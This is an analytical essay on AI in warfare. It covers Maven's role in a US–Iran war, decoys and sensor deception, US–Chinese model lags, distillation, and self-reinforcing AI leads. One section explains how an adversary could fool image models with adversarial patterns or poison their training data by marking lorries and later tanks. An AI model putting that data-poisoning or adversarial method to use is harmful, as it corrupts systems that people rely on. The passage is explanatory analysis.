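Some officers at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, officials told Bloomberg, but it didn't. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that there is no evidence the software malfunctioned, and that Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its flaws. This is an especially dangerous form of automation bias, because the officers relied on Maven for a check it was apparently not performing. Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them said they had already found anomalies. So AI might reduce such errors if commanders use some of the time it saves for checking.

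Nobody has published an error rate for the campaign. A 1% error rate across the 13,000 targets would mean 130 wrong sites. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven has made American targeting more accurate. The Pentagon's report on Minab could help, but in October officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. It had apparently not appeared by early December.

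### What the strikes achieved

The main evidence that AI made a difference is the decline in Iran's counterattacks. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said on 10 March that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83% and ballistic missile attacks by 90% since the war began. The Washington Post's sources credited Maven and Claude with helping to reduce Iran's ability to strike back. That is plausible, since a staff that works faster can send an aircraft to a launcher before it moves. But Iraq's Scud launches fell by about 80% in 1991, when the coalition had no such software. Stealth aircraft and the heavy damage to Iran's air defences the year before could also help explain the decline, and Iranian crews may have been hiding or saving missiles.

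American surveillance also had gaps. On 1 March an Iranian drone that no radar detected killed six American soldiers at a command post in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. An Army review concluded that commanders had made every effort to protect them, but soldiers said they had seen prewar intelligence that put the post on an Iranian target list, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Requests for an anti-drone system had failed. Associated Press' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* describes sworn statements in which several soldiers said small drones had hovered over the port the night before the attack and apparently watched how the soldiers reacted. "They knew when, where, and how to hit us," one said. The United States had far better AI than Iran but didn't act on a warning, and Iran knew enough about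 this one building to destroy it.

A ceasefire came in April. The two governments signed a memorandum in June, but it soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that on 4 December Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions. The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Trump said he no longer needed a deal. American forces had damaged or destroyed more than 150 Iranian vessels by 28 March, but Iran could still threaten tankers with mines. Defense One's article on Claude had noted in March that there was no causal mechanism by which hitting the targets would achieve the aims of the war, a problem that faster targeting could not fix.

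### An AI leader against an equal

No war has yet set a leader in AI against an opponent of nearly equal military strength. Russia and Ukraine are closely enough matched to have fought for years, but neither builds frontier models. Israel and the United States had much better AI than Hamas and Iran, but they also had much better aircraft, satellites and spies. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 had air superiority without modern AI and won quickly. No state that leads in AI has yet fought without control of the air, as the United States might well have to do in a war with China near the Chinese coast.

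Such a war would test Maven in ways that the war with Iran could not. Maven depends on satellites, data links and computing centres, and an equal enemy could attack all of them from the first hour. It could also shoot down many of the aircraft that Maven assigns to targets, so a list of 1,000 targets might lead to only 100 strikes. But speed might matter more against an enemy who shoots back quickly than it did against Iran, where American aircraft could usually return the next day. Estimates of AI's value based on the campaigns in Gaza and Iran may therefore be too low as easily as too high.

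These wars also can't show how much a short lead in AI would help, since the United States was far more than six months ahead of Iran. If an enemy had its own version of Maven running last year's models, both staffs might find targets faster than their forces could strike them, and the better model would add little. Or the better model might spot decoys that the older one missed.

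## Can the weaker side hide or deceive its way out?

A state that trails in AI does not need equally good models if it can keep the leader from learning much about it. It can hide its forces, or surround them with so many false signs that no model can distinguish these from real ones. AI helps with both hiding and finding, so it isn't obvious which side gains more.

The American officers who predicted a transparent battlefield in the 1990s expected finders to beat hiders. The defence analyst Paul Scharre also expects AI to make hiding harder, but he adds in *Hyperwar* that this will make camouflage and decoys more important. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) think in *Military Deception* that AI could help hiders at least as much as finders. A hider can study his own forces in full, while a finder has to work from noisy, incomplete and possibly false data.

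### Twenty shelters and one missile

Suppose a state hides one missile in one of 20 identical shelters, chosen at random, and its enemy can destroy five shelters. The enemy has a 25% chance of destroying the missile. No AI model can raise that chance by reasoning alone, because a truly random choice leaves no pattern to discover. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters on this principle, but President Reagan cancelled it.

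Suppose the enemy now has a sensor that flags the real shelter 90% of the time and an empty one 20% of the time. On average it produces 0.9 correct flags and 19 × 0.2 = 3.8 false ones, so the chance that a flagged shelter holds the missile is 0.9/4.7, or about 19%, up from 5%. Because the enemy has five weapons and usually only about five flagged shelters to choose from, its chance of destroying the missile rises to about 83%.

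The hider responds with decoys that make the sensor flag empty shelters 80% of the time. The sensor now gives about 15 false flags, and a flagged shelter has only a 5.6% chance of holding the missile.

| Enemy's information | Chance that a flagged shelter holds the missile | Chance that five weapons destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor | 5% (any shelter) | 25% |
| Sensor, no decoys | 19% | 83% |
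| Sensor and decoys | 5.6% | 28% |

The decoys raise the rate of false flags from 20% to 80%, while the sensor still flags the real missile 90% of the time. The ratio of the correct-flag rate to the false-flag rate therefore falls from 4.5 to 1.125, and at a ratio of 1 the sensor is worthless. Camouflage that made the real shelter look empty would also lower the ratio. Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) devotes an appendix to analysing camouflage and deception this way, using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

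Real hiders rarely move this randomly. If the missile's crew spends half its nights in the four shelters nearest its barracks, an enemy who notices can hit those four and one other, and destroy the missile about 53% of the time without any sensor. AI models are good at detecting such habits. The crew could choose a shelter at random every evening, but somebody still has to know which one in order to deliver fuel and orders. If the leading state's hackers can read those orders, neither random movement nor decoys will protect the missile.

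The finder also benefits from more time. If the missile stays put while the sensor takes 100 independent looks at each shelter, the sensor will flag the real shelter about 90 times and each empty one about 80 times. The finder can then hit the five shelters with the most flags and will almost certainly destroy the missile. The hider has to move the missile before the finder has taken enough looks to tell the shelters apart, or build decoys that fool the sensor in the same way every time.

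### Four competitions

RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the armed forces, has examined how AI might affect the contest between hiding and finding. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) also covers quantity against quality, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Burdette and colleagues call their assessment preliminary. Geist is one of the seven authors, so the report is not independent support for his views.

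ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a forecast that AI will favour large numbers of cheap machines. In its example, 300 excellent jets, each nine times as lethal as a drone, face 950 simpler drones. The Lanchester square law, a model from the First World War, calculates a force's strength by multiplying the quality of one unit by the square of the number of units. The jets score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. A robotic fighter costs an estimated 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20, so 950 drones would cost about as much as 200 crewed fighters.

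However, the law assumes that every unit can see and shoot at every enemy unit. If the jets know where the drones are and can fire from beyond the drones' range, numbers matter much less. So a follower that relies on mass also has to prevent the leader from gaining that information superiority.

According to the report, armies will probably keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the aims and local commanders decide how to achieve them. AI makes both headquarters and front-line units more capable, but each still knows things that the other doesn't. In cyberspace, AI may favour the defence by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws, but an attacker who takes over the AI guarding a network could gain access to all of it.

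The report predicts that the fog of war will persist and may thicken. Its main reason is what Geist and Blumenthal named a "fog of war machine" in 2019, software that continuously plans deception. According to ScienceBlog, it would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, move troops when no satellite is overhead, generate fake radio traffic, and occasionally reveal real forces where this would add to the confusion. A review of Geist's book in Insight Turkey also lists radar deception and feeding false information into the enemy's data in real time.

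A hider can overwhelm a search by creating false signals faster than the finder can check them. If the finder has 20 drones and each needs ten minutes to inspect a suspicious object, the finder can check 120 objects an hour. A hider who creates 200 decoys an hour adds 80 objects to the backlog each hour, leaving 800 unchecked after ten hours. A better AI model would help the finder if it could dismiss most decoys from the first image. Otherwise, the number and speed of the drones would limit the search.

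Geist and Blumenthal explain how machine learning could make the false signals convincing. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces fakes while another tries to detect them, and each improves in response to the other. The method became famous for photographs of people who don't exist, but it could also imitate the sensor readings of a missile launcher. A similar method produced a picture that looks like a room at first glance but contains no recognisable object. If a hider could do the same to a landscape, neither people nor machines could interpret the finder's data.

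The stronger side can also use deception. Burdette and colleagues advise the US military, the likely leader, to exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". The leader may even be better at deception, because a deceiver needs to know what the enemy believes. In 1944 the British convinced the Germans that the main Allied landing would come at the Pas-de-Calais rather than in Normandy. Their planners worked unsystematically, but they could check their progress by reading German messages through Ultra. A follower without such a source would have to guess which of its decoys were working. Other states might help it, since New America, an American think tank, considers it almost certain that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea share lessons on deception.

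### Can a computer be fast enough?

Geist makes a more general argument, based on theoretical computer science, that no computer, however powerful, can be relied on to lift the fog of war. He gives two separate reasons, according to the Stanford scholar Herbert Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025).

The data may be wrong, because sensors fail and spies pass on stories that the enemy has planted. To make sense of such data, an analyst needs a theory about which reports to ignore, and more reports help only if that theory is roughly right. The theory can't come from the data alone, because any data that supported it could be false too.

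The other reason is computational complexity, or how quickly the work a problem requires increases as the problem grows. Additional sensors can rule out false pictures of the battlefield, but a computer has to compare each new report with those it already has. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND paper describes this data fusion as NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems that have resisted decades of effort. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

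Decoys can quickly increase the work of matching sensor reports to vehicles. In a simple version of the task, three sensors each report ten vehicles, and a computer has to decide which reports refer to the same vehicle. There are 3.6 million ways to match the second sensor's reports to the first's, and as many for the third's, which makes about 13 trillion combinations. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second can check them all in under four hours. If the hider adds ten decoys, so that each sensor reports 20 vehicles, the number of combinations rises to about 6 × 10³⁶. A computer a billion times faster would then need about 190 billion years.

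A well-designed program wouldn't check every combination, though. Suppose that the 20 vehicles stand in ten pairs, with many kilometres between one pair and the next. Reports from different places can't refer to the same vehicle, so the program can sort out each pair separately by checking four combinations. It checks 40 in all and finishes instantly, even though the general problem is as hard as before.

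*10 quick takes about AGI* makes a stronger form of this objection, that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do. The theory's results mainly concern methods that must solve every case of a problem, however large. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) accepts that much of AI consists of shortcuts that work well in practice on problems that are intractable in the worst case. But it argues that the shortcuts have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence could not find good approximate solutions to some classes of problems.

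Lin takes a middle position. A commander may never face the worst case, and a computer can often find a nearly optimal answer with far less work than finding the best one would take, if its designers understand the problem well enough to simplify it correctly. But a nearly optimal answer is more useful for some tasks than for others. A delivery route that is 5% longer than necessary uses a little more fuel, whereas the second-best explanation of some radar signals may place a missile launcher in the wrong valley.

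The best defence of Geist's argument is that the hider can make the finder's problem harder. An army can park decoys close together so that the finder can't use distance to tell them apart, whereas a delivery company's customers don't move house to make its routes harder to plan. Geist and Blumenthal add that fusion programs have to use approximations that are sometimes wrong, and that an enemy could look for and exploit those errors. They reported in 2019 that existing systems worked fairly well with little noise and clutter but deteriorated quickly in harder conditions. Even so, the hider has to know what confuses the finder's software and create it with real trucks, balloons and radios.

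Complexity theory therefore shows that no computer can guarantee a complete picture of every possible battlefield, but not that the state leading in AI would fail to find a particular enemy's forces. Geist's point about data seems more important. In the shelter example, the calculations are simple enough for a schoolchild, but the missile is still fairly safe because the information that would reveal it never reaches the enemy. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* makes a similar point about hard targets such as North Korea, where AI systems can have plenty of data and still lack the data they need.

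This limit would apply to much more capable AI too. *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (Geist and Moon, 2025) proposes a preliminary framework for identifying fundamental limits on AGI, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists incomplete knowledge and the finite precision of measurements among the constraints on very advanced AI. But such limits apply only to what the sensors miss. A very capable model might infer a great deal from traces the hider didn't know he had left, and nobody can say in advance how much.

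### Fooling the model itself

Decoys and camouflage would mislead a human analyst too, but other tricks work only on machines. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a paper published by Australia's defence department, describes the main military use of AI in the short to medium term as "find and fool". AI finds objects in a cluttered scene faster and better than people do, but an enemy can fool it.

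One way the weaker side can deceive the leader's AI is to give it misleading inputs. An image model recognises a tank by statistical regularities in the pixels, some of which no person would notice. A pattern that disturbs those regularities can make the model classify the tank as a lorry, even though a person would still see a tank. The weaker side needs to know a good deal about the model to design such patterns reliably. It may be able to test them on a similar model, because patterns that fool one model sometimes fool others.

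A follower can also corrupt the data the leader's model learns from. For years, it might paint the same small mark on lorries where the leader's satellites can photograph them. A model trained on those photographs might learn that the mark means "lorry", and on the first day of a war the follower would paint it on its tanks. This may fail because the leader trains its model on other pictures or notices the mark, and the follower can't test the trick without revealing it.

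AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists this vulnerability to deliberate manipulation among the reasons governments are unlikely to let AI make nuclear decisions. A leader may accept more risk when using AI to find ordinary targets, especially if people check the results. But as the Minab strike showed, officers may rely on software for checks it doesn't perform.

### More sensors and better checks

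The finder's main reply is to use several kinds of sensors. An inflatable tank may fool a camera but not a radar, and a metal decoy that fools both may still lack the heat of a real engine. Writers on deception call the principle Jones's Lemma, after R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence in the Second World War. It holds that deception becomes harder as the target gains more channels of information, but also more convincing if the deceiver controls several of them. In *Games, Deception, and Jones' Lemma*, Fuchs and Khargonekar model this as a game between a player with a network of sensors and an opponent who can deceive those sensors, and their solutions reproduce the lemma.

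In the shelter example, suppose the enemy adds a different kind of sensor that the decoys don't affect. It also flags the real shelter 90% of the time, but it flags empty ones only 20% of the time. If the two sensors err independently, a shelter that both flag has about a 21% chance of holding the missile, slightly more than a flagged shelter had before the hider bought any decoys. If he improves the decoys so that the new sensor also flags 80% of the empty shelters, the chance falls to about 6%. Each new kind of sensor therefore forces the hider to improve every decoy, and a sensor he doesn't know about may defeat them all.

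A leader can also compare the answers of models trained on different data, since a single pattern is less likely to fool all of them. It can pay people to attack its own systems before an enemy does. It can also monitor behaviour as well as appearance. A real missile unit needs food, fuel and guards, and using an AI model to follow every truck in a district for a month might reveal that nobody visits 12 of the 20 shelters. The hider would then have to send trucks to all 20.

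Programs that detect fakes are a less reliable defence. Geist and Blumenthal point out that these programs need genuine examples for comparison, and that a careful hider will provide few. The hider might even add artificial oddities to his real radio traffic in peacetime, so that the real signals look fake.

The hiding state can also rehearse. Lin argues that it usually knows its own weapons better than its enemy does and can test countermeasures in its own simulations, while the attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will face. When radar made aircraft visible, air forces responded by jamming it, flying low and dropping chaff, strips of metal that fill a radar screen with false echoes. Lin expects states to respond to AI-assisted sensors in the same way. He is probably right, but the countermeasures also have to be ready in time, and a poor state may not be able to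 afford new decoys every year.

### What hiding costs

Hiding also makes armed forces worse at fighting, partly because they have to disperse. The Lanchester square law shows how large this effect can be. If 100 tanks fight together against 80 equally good ones, they win and about 60 survive. If they have split into two groups of 50 to avoid detection and the 80 attack one group after the other, all 100 are lost and the enemy still has about 37. By forcing its opponent to disperse, a state with a lead in AI may therefore win battles it would otherwise lose, even if it never finds most of the opponent's forces.

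Staying silent also makes it harder for a force to operate. A unit that switches on its radio only once every six hours receives its orders three hours late on average. A ship that turns off its radar is harder to find but sees less. Newman (2016) describes how commanders have to decide whether to strike, transmit or move when their information is incomplete and perhaps false. Hiding makes these decisions harder for a force's own commanders too, because headquarters loses track of its units, and decoys and fake messages may confuse neighbouring friendly units.

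Deception uses people and equipment that could otherwise fight. Geist and Blumenthal consider this a major reason commanders have used deception less than its successes would suggest, and they warn that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than useless. For example, if the leader recognises ten false airfields as fakes, it learns where its opponent doesn't want it to look. Deception also doesn't protect a real target once a strike hits it.

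Some forces can do their job while hidden, but others have to expose themselves. A few missiles that survive in the woods can still threaten an enemy's cities. A navy escorting merchant ships past a blockade has to sail where the enemy expects it, and if it stays hidden, the blockade succeeds without a battle.

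## How long does a lead last, and does it reach the armed forces?

A state with weaker AI can try to catch up with the leader as well as hide from it. In 2026 the best Chinese models that outsiders could test were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. Whether such a lead helps American forces depends on how quickly they start using new models, and armed forces often take years to adopt a new technology.

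### Four months or eight?

Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and alter the model. The best American models are closed, so customers can use them only through a service that the developer controls. Because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, comparing open with closed models is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States.

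The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's direct comparison of Chinese and American models shows a longer lag, with Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months since 2023, and a range of four to 14.

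The lag also depends on how one measures it. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on the index in April 2026. In Epoch AI's table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5, so by that measure Kimi was at least five months behind. But three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace Moonshot would need six to seven months to reach GPT-5.5 Pro's score.

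The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models attack computer networks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* put the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), matched American models four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders, and results on cyber tasks are weak evidence about other fields.

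In May, the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier. It tested models in five fields, including mathematics and cybersecurity, and used all the results together to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On the resulting scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek's model scored 800. This gap means that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

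DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some unpublished ones. This makes its figure more credible, since developers can train a model for a public test. *How far behind are open models* similarly found that public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. However, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing, while an independent index shows it holding fairly steady.

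Others think the lead is already gone. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" in the spring, with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 had beaten two leading American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Both claims rely on Arena, a ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers.

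But a week after Kimi K3 came out, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models at cyberattacks. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 did so with none. Both this assessment and the web page comparison can be right, because someone choosing the nicer of two pages may see no difference between models that are far apart at breaking into networks.

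Even in cybersecurity, the lag may be shrinking. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that one can no longer assume a safe six-month lead there. It cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, only a month or two longer than that five-month gap.

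These comparisons can't include models that nobody outside the developer has seen. American companies may have stronger models than they sell. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief (2026) that China has private models too, and that the true gap could therefore be smaller or larger than the public one.

A lag measured in months also leaves out computing power. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million chips dedicated to AI. If two states had equally good models but one had enough chips to run ten times as many copies, the lag would be zero, yet the state with more chips could search ten times as many networks or read ten times as many intercepted messages.

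### What a month is worth

To convert a lead in months into a difference in capability, researchers measure how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete. If this task length doubles every *d* months, a leader *L* months ahead has models that can complete tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as its rival's models can. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a doubling time of seven months from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. More recent estimates are closer to four months.

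| Lag | Leader's advantage if length doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 7 months | 3.4 times | 2 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 2.2 times |

The same lag therefore gives the leader a larger advantage when progress is faster. If the length of the tasks AI can automate doubles every four months, a follower seven months behind can automate tasks of about three hours when the leader can automate tasks of ten hours.

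How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the task. Suppose that breaking into a certain ministry's network would take a skilled hacker eight hours. If the leader's model can do tasks that would take such a hacker ten hours, and the follower's model, four months behind, can do only five-hour tasks, only the leader can automate the attack. The follower will be able to automate it too within three months. By then the leader may have copied the ministry's files and left itself a hidden way back in, and it keeps both after the follower has caught up.

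For other tasks, the older model is good enough. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users, so the model could infer a flaw from its fix.

### How a follower catches up

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers and any reasoning the stronger model shows. This replaces part of the expensive search for patterns in raw data and works even on closed models. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, considers distillation a major reason the American lead has narrowed despite controls on chip exports since 2022.

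Elbaum supports this with a 2023 Stanford experiment, in which researchers spent $600 to make a model that followed instructions about as well as a much more expensive one. He compares that with the $82,000 it cost to train Meta's Llama. But the $600 paid only for teaching Llama, which was already trained, to imitate answers from an OpenAI model. Distillation makes catching up cheaper, but the follower still needs a good model of its own to start from, and the chips to train it.

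According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites Kimi's weak cyber results as some support for this. Public versions of American models have safeguards against many cyber requests, so a model trained on their answers would have learned little about attacks. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into cyber skills.

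Nobody outside these companies knows how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Better defences against it might provide a clue. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation. But tighter chip controls could also cause such a lag, so it would not settle how much distillation had contributed.

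Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place liaison officers in the leading companies and, when the officers see a breakthrough, arrange a period of exclusive military access before public release. If rivals need four months to copy a model after its release, three months of exclusive access would extend the lead to seven. But forces that need longer than three months to put the model to use would gain nothing from it before the public release. The company would lose three months of sales, and defenders of civilian networks would also have to wait for the model.

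Theft could close the gap much faster. The weights of even a very large model fit on a few hard drives, and a spy who copied them would give the follower the model without the cost of training it. The follower would still need chips to run the model, and might soon fall behind again without the leader's training methods. Some methods also spread when researchers publish them or change jobs.

When Chinese companies publish their models' weights, they give the United States a small information advantage on top of its lead. American intelligence agencies, like anyone else, can examine the weights directly to find out what the models can do, whereas Chinese agencies can only send questions to the closed American models.

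### When a lead feeds on itself

Some writers expect a lead to grow instead of shrinking. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "dominance doctrine". In their account, once AI models can do most AI research, human researchers no longer limit the pace, so whoever has the best models improves them fastest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom they quote, thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In his view, those months could separate AI about as capable as people from AI far more capable.

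A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose the leader's AI doubles in capability in four months, and each later doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before because the AI helps to improve itself. The follower improves in the same way but starts four months later.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
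| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 times |
| 11 | 4 | 2 | 4 times |
| 14 | 7 | 3.4 | 12 times |

The follower stays four months behind, but the leader's advantage grows from twofold to twelvefold. A steady lag in months is therefore not evidence against Aschenbrenner's argument. A more useful test is whether progress at the frontier is speeding up.

So far the evidence is mixed. Task lengths now double about every four months, down from about seven, as the argument would predict. But Epoch AI finds that its index, which began to rise faster when the first models trained to reason at length appeared, has risen in a straight line since September 2024. A new training method could explain the faster rise without any self-improvement. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up"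 afterwards. At the end of 2026, several Chinese companies were still only months behind, though the prediction was about the years that follow.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said that their own models speed up their research, according to The Decoder. It is hard to tell how much faster research goes overall, because a model may write code quickly while experiments may still have to wait for chips. If the claims are true, the follower is speeding up too, and the leader would pull away mainly because it has more computing power to run more AI researchers and experiments at once. Proponents reply that AI could also design better chips. That would help, but somebody would still have to manufacture them, and a new factory takes years to build.

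A leader may also have to pause training. If a company stops for two months to fix a safety failure while its rival continues, a four-month lead shrinks to two months. The pause sets the leader back further if leads compound. In the example above, it would reduce the leader's advantage at its seventh doubling from a factor of twelve to about five. The follower might also lose some time if it depends on distilling the leader's new models.

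The measurements could also miss the start of such a process. A company whose models had become very good at AI research might keep the best ones for its own use, partly to stop others from distilling them. The gap between public models would then look small while the real gap grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Amadori and colleagues also quote, thinks a leader could plausibly make its advantage permanent one day. But he lists several assumptions behind this, including that the leader can maintain its lead indefinitely, and none of the 2026 figures tests that assumption.

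### New models, old armies

If two states are equally slow to field new AI models, a lead of a few months carries over to their armed forces. For example, if each takes two years to field a model and one side's models are four months ahead, its forces will also be four months ahead. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" for war because armed forces take years to turn AI into an advantage on the battlefield, but this does not follow if both sides face the same delay.

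The follower's forces can have the better model if they receive new models faster than the leader's forces do. Suppose that the leader's forces receive a model 24 months after its developer finishes it, and the follower's forces receive one after 12 months. Because the follower is four months behind, its forces' 12-month-old model is as good as the one the leader's developer finished 16 months ago. The leader's forces are still using a model from 24 months ago, so the follower's forces are eight months ahead.

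In general, the leader's military lead is the lag between the two states' models, plus the time the follower takes to field its model, minus the time the leader takes to field its own.

| Lag between models | Leader's delay | Follower's delay | Whose forces have the better model? | Advantage if capability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24 months | 24 months | Leader's, by 4 months | 2 times |
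| 4 months | 24 months | 12 months | Follower's, by 8 months | 4 times |
| 4 months | 1 month | 12 months | Leader's, by 15 months | 13 times |

A state with a short lead in models can gain more by speeding up their deployment than by lengthening the lead. Many of the former officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared armed forces that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

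The delay before an army can use a new AI model varies greatly with the task. An analyst who uses a model through a web browser can switch to a new one the day it becomes available. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. Putting a model into a drone or a missile takes much longer, because engineers have to fit it to the hardware and test it. An AI lead is therefore likely to reach intelligence staffs and hackers long before it reaches front-line units.

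Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy on 9 January 2026. It states that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly, and aims to give the forces the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Meeting that goal, which corresponds to the last row of the table, would be worth far more than a few extra months of lead. The Cipher Brief reports that the budget did not match the strategy. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that most programmes get stuck between a prototype and something soldiers trust because they lack clean data, clear authority and links to older systems.

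### The dispute with Anthropic

The American government doesn't own the frontier models it relies on, so it also needs their makers' agreement. Anthropic was the first AI company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it signed a Pentagon contract worth $200 million. Talks over the terms of use broke down in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American firm, and Anthropic sued.

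The Pentagon reasonably objects to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations it may carry out, especially in wartime. Anthropic argues that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and a manufacturer may well know its product's weaknesses better than the buyer. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that treating companies like Anthropic as security risks was "a strategic gift to Beijing".

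The dispute did not immediately stop American forces from using Claude in the war with Iran. But replacing a model that staff have built into their work takes time. If fitting and testing a substitute takes six months, the switch loses more time than a four-month lead provides, even if the substitute is just as good. A state with several leading companies can at least turn to another one. It could also write the limits on use into law, so that they no longer depended on a contract with one company.

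### Is China's army faster?

China's government can direct private companies more easily than the American government can. The Cipher Brief describes a centralised system that enlists civilian AI companies to help modernise China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It concludes that China could put its technology sector to work for the military "tomorrow". It also reports that China is quickly deploying autonomous drones and adding drone swarms to its military doctrine.

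There is less evidence that the PLA uses frontier models. The clearest example The Cipher Brief gives is DeepSeek's role in modernising military healthcare, which is very different from choosing targets. Beijing can order a company's engineers to a base, but that alone can't clean up the army's data or teach officers when to distrust a model. The PLA has also not fought a major war since 1979, whereas American staffs have used Maven in combat and learned from its failures. The 12-month delay in the example above is only an assumption, and the real delay could be longer for China than for the United States.

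China may have an advantage where communications fail. According to The Cipher Brief, most military AI works only with a network connection, and OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows access to its models only through the cloud. The US Army began a project in March 2026 to develop AI for units with poor communications, but is still at an early stage. An open-weight model can run on a unit's own computers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the frontier by a year or less.

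An American unit that lost its connection might therefore have to fall back on a model up to a year behind the frontier, and a lead of four to eight months would no longer help it. A Chinese unit could run a small Chinese model that was at least as good. The American unit might not be able to use the same model, because Congress has banned the Defense Department from using DeepSeek. The House Homeland Security Committee says the United States has no open-weight alternative that can compete with the Chinese models on both price and performance.

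## Could a lead in AI expose an enemy's nuclear forces?

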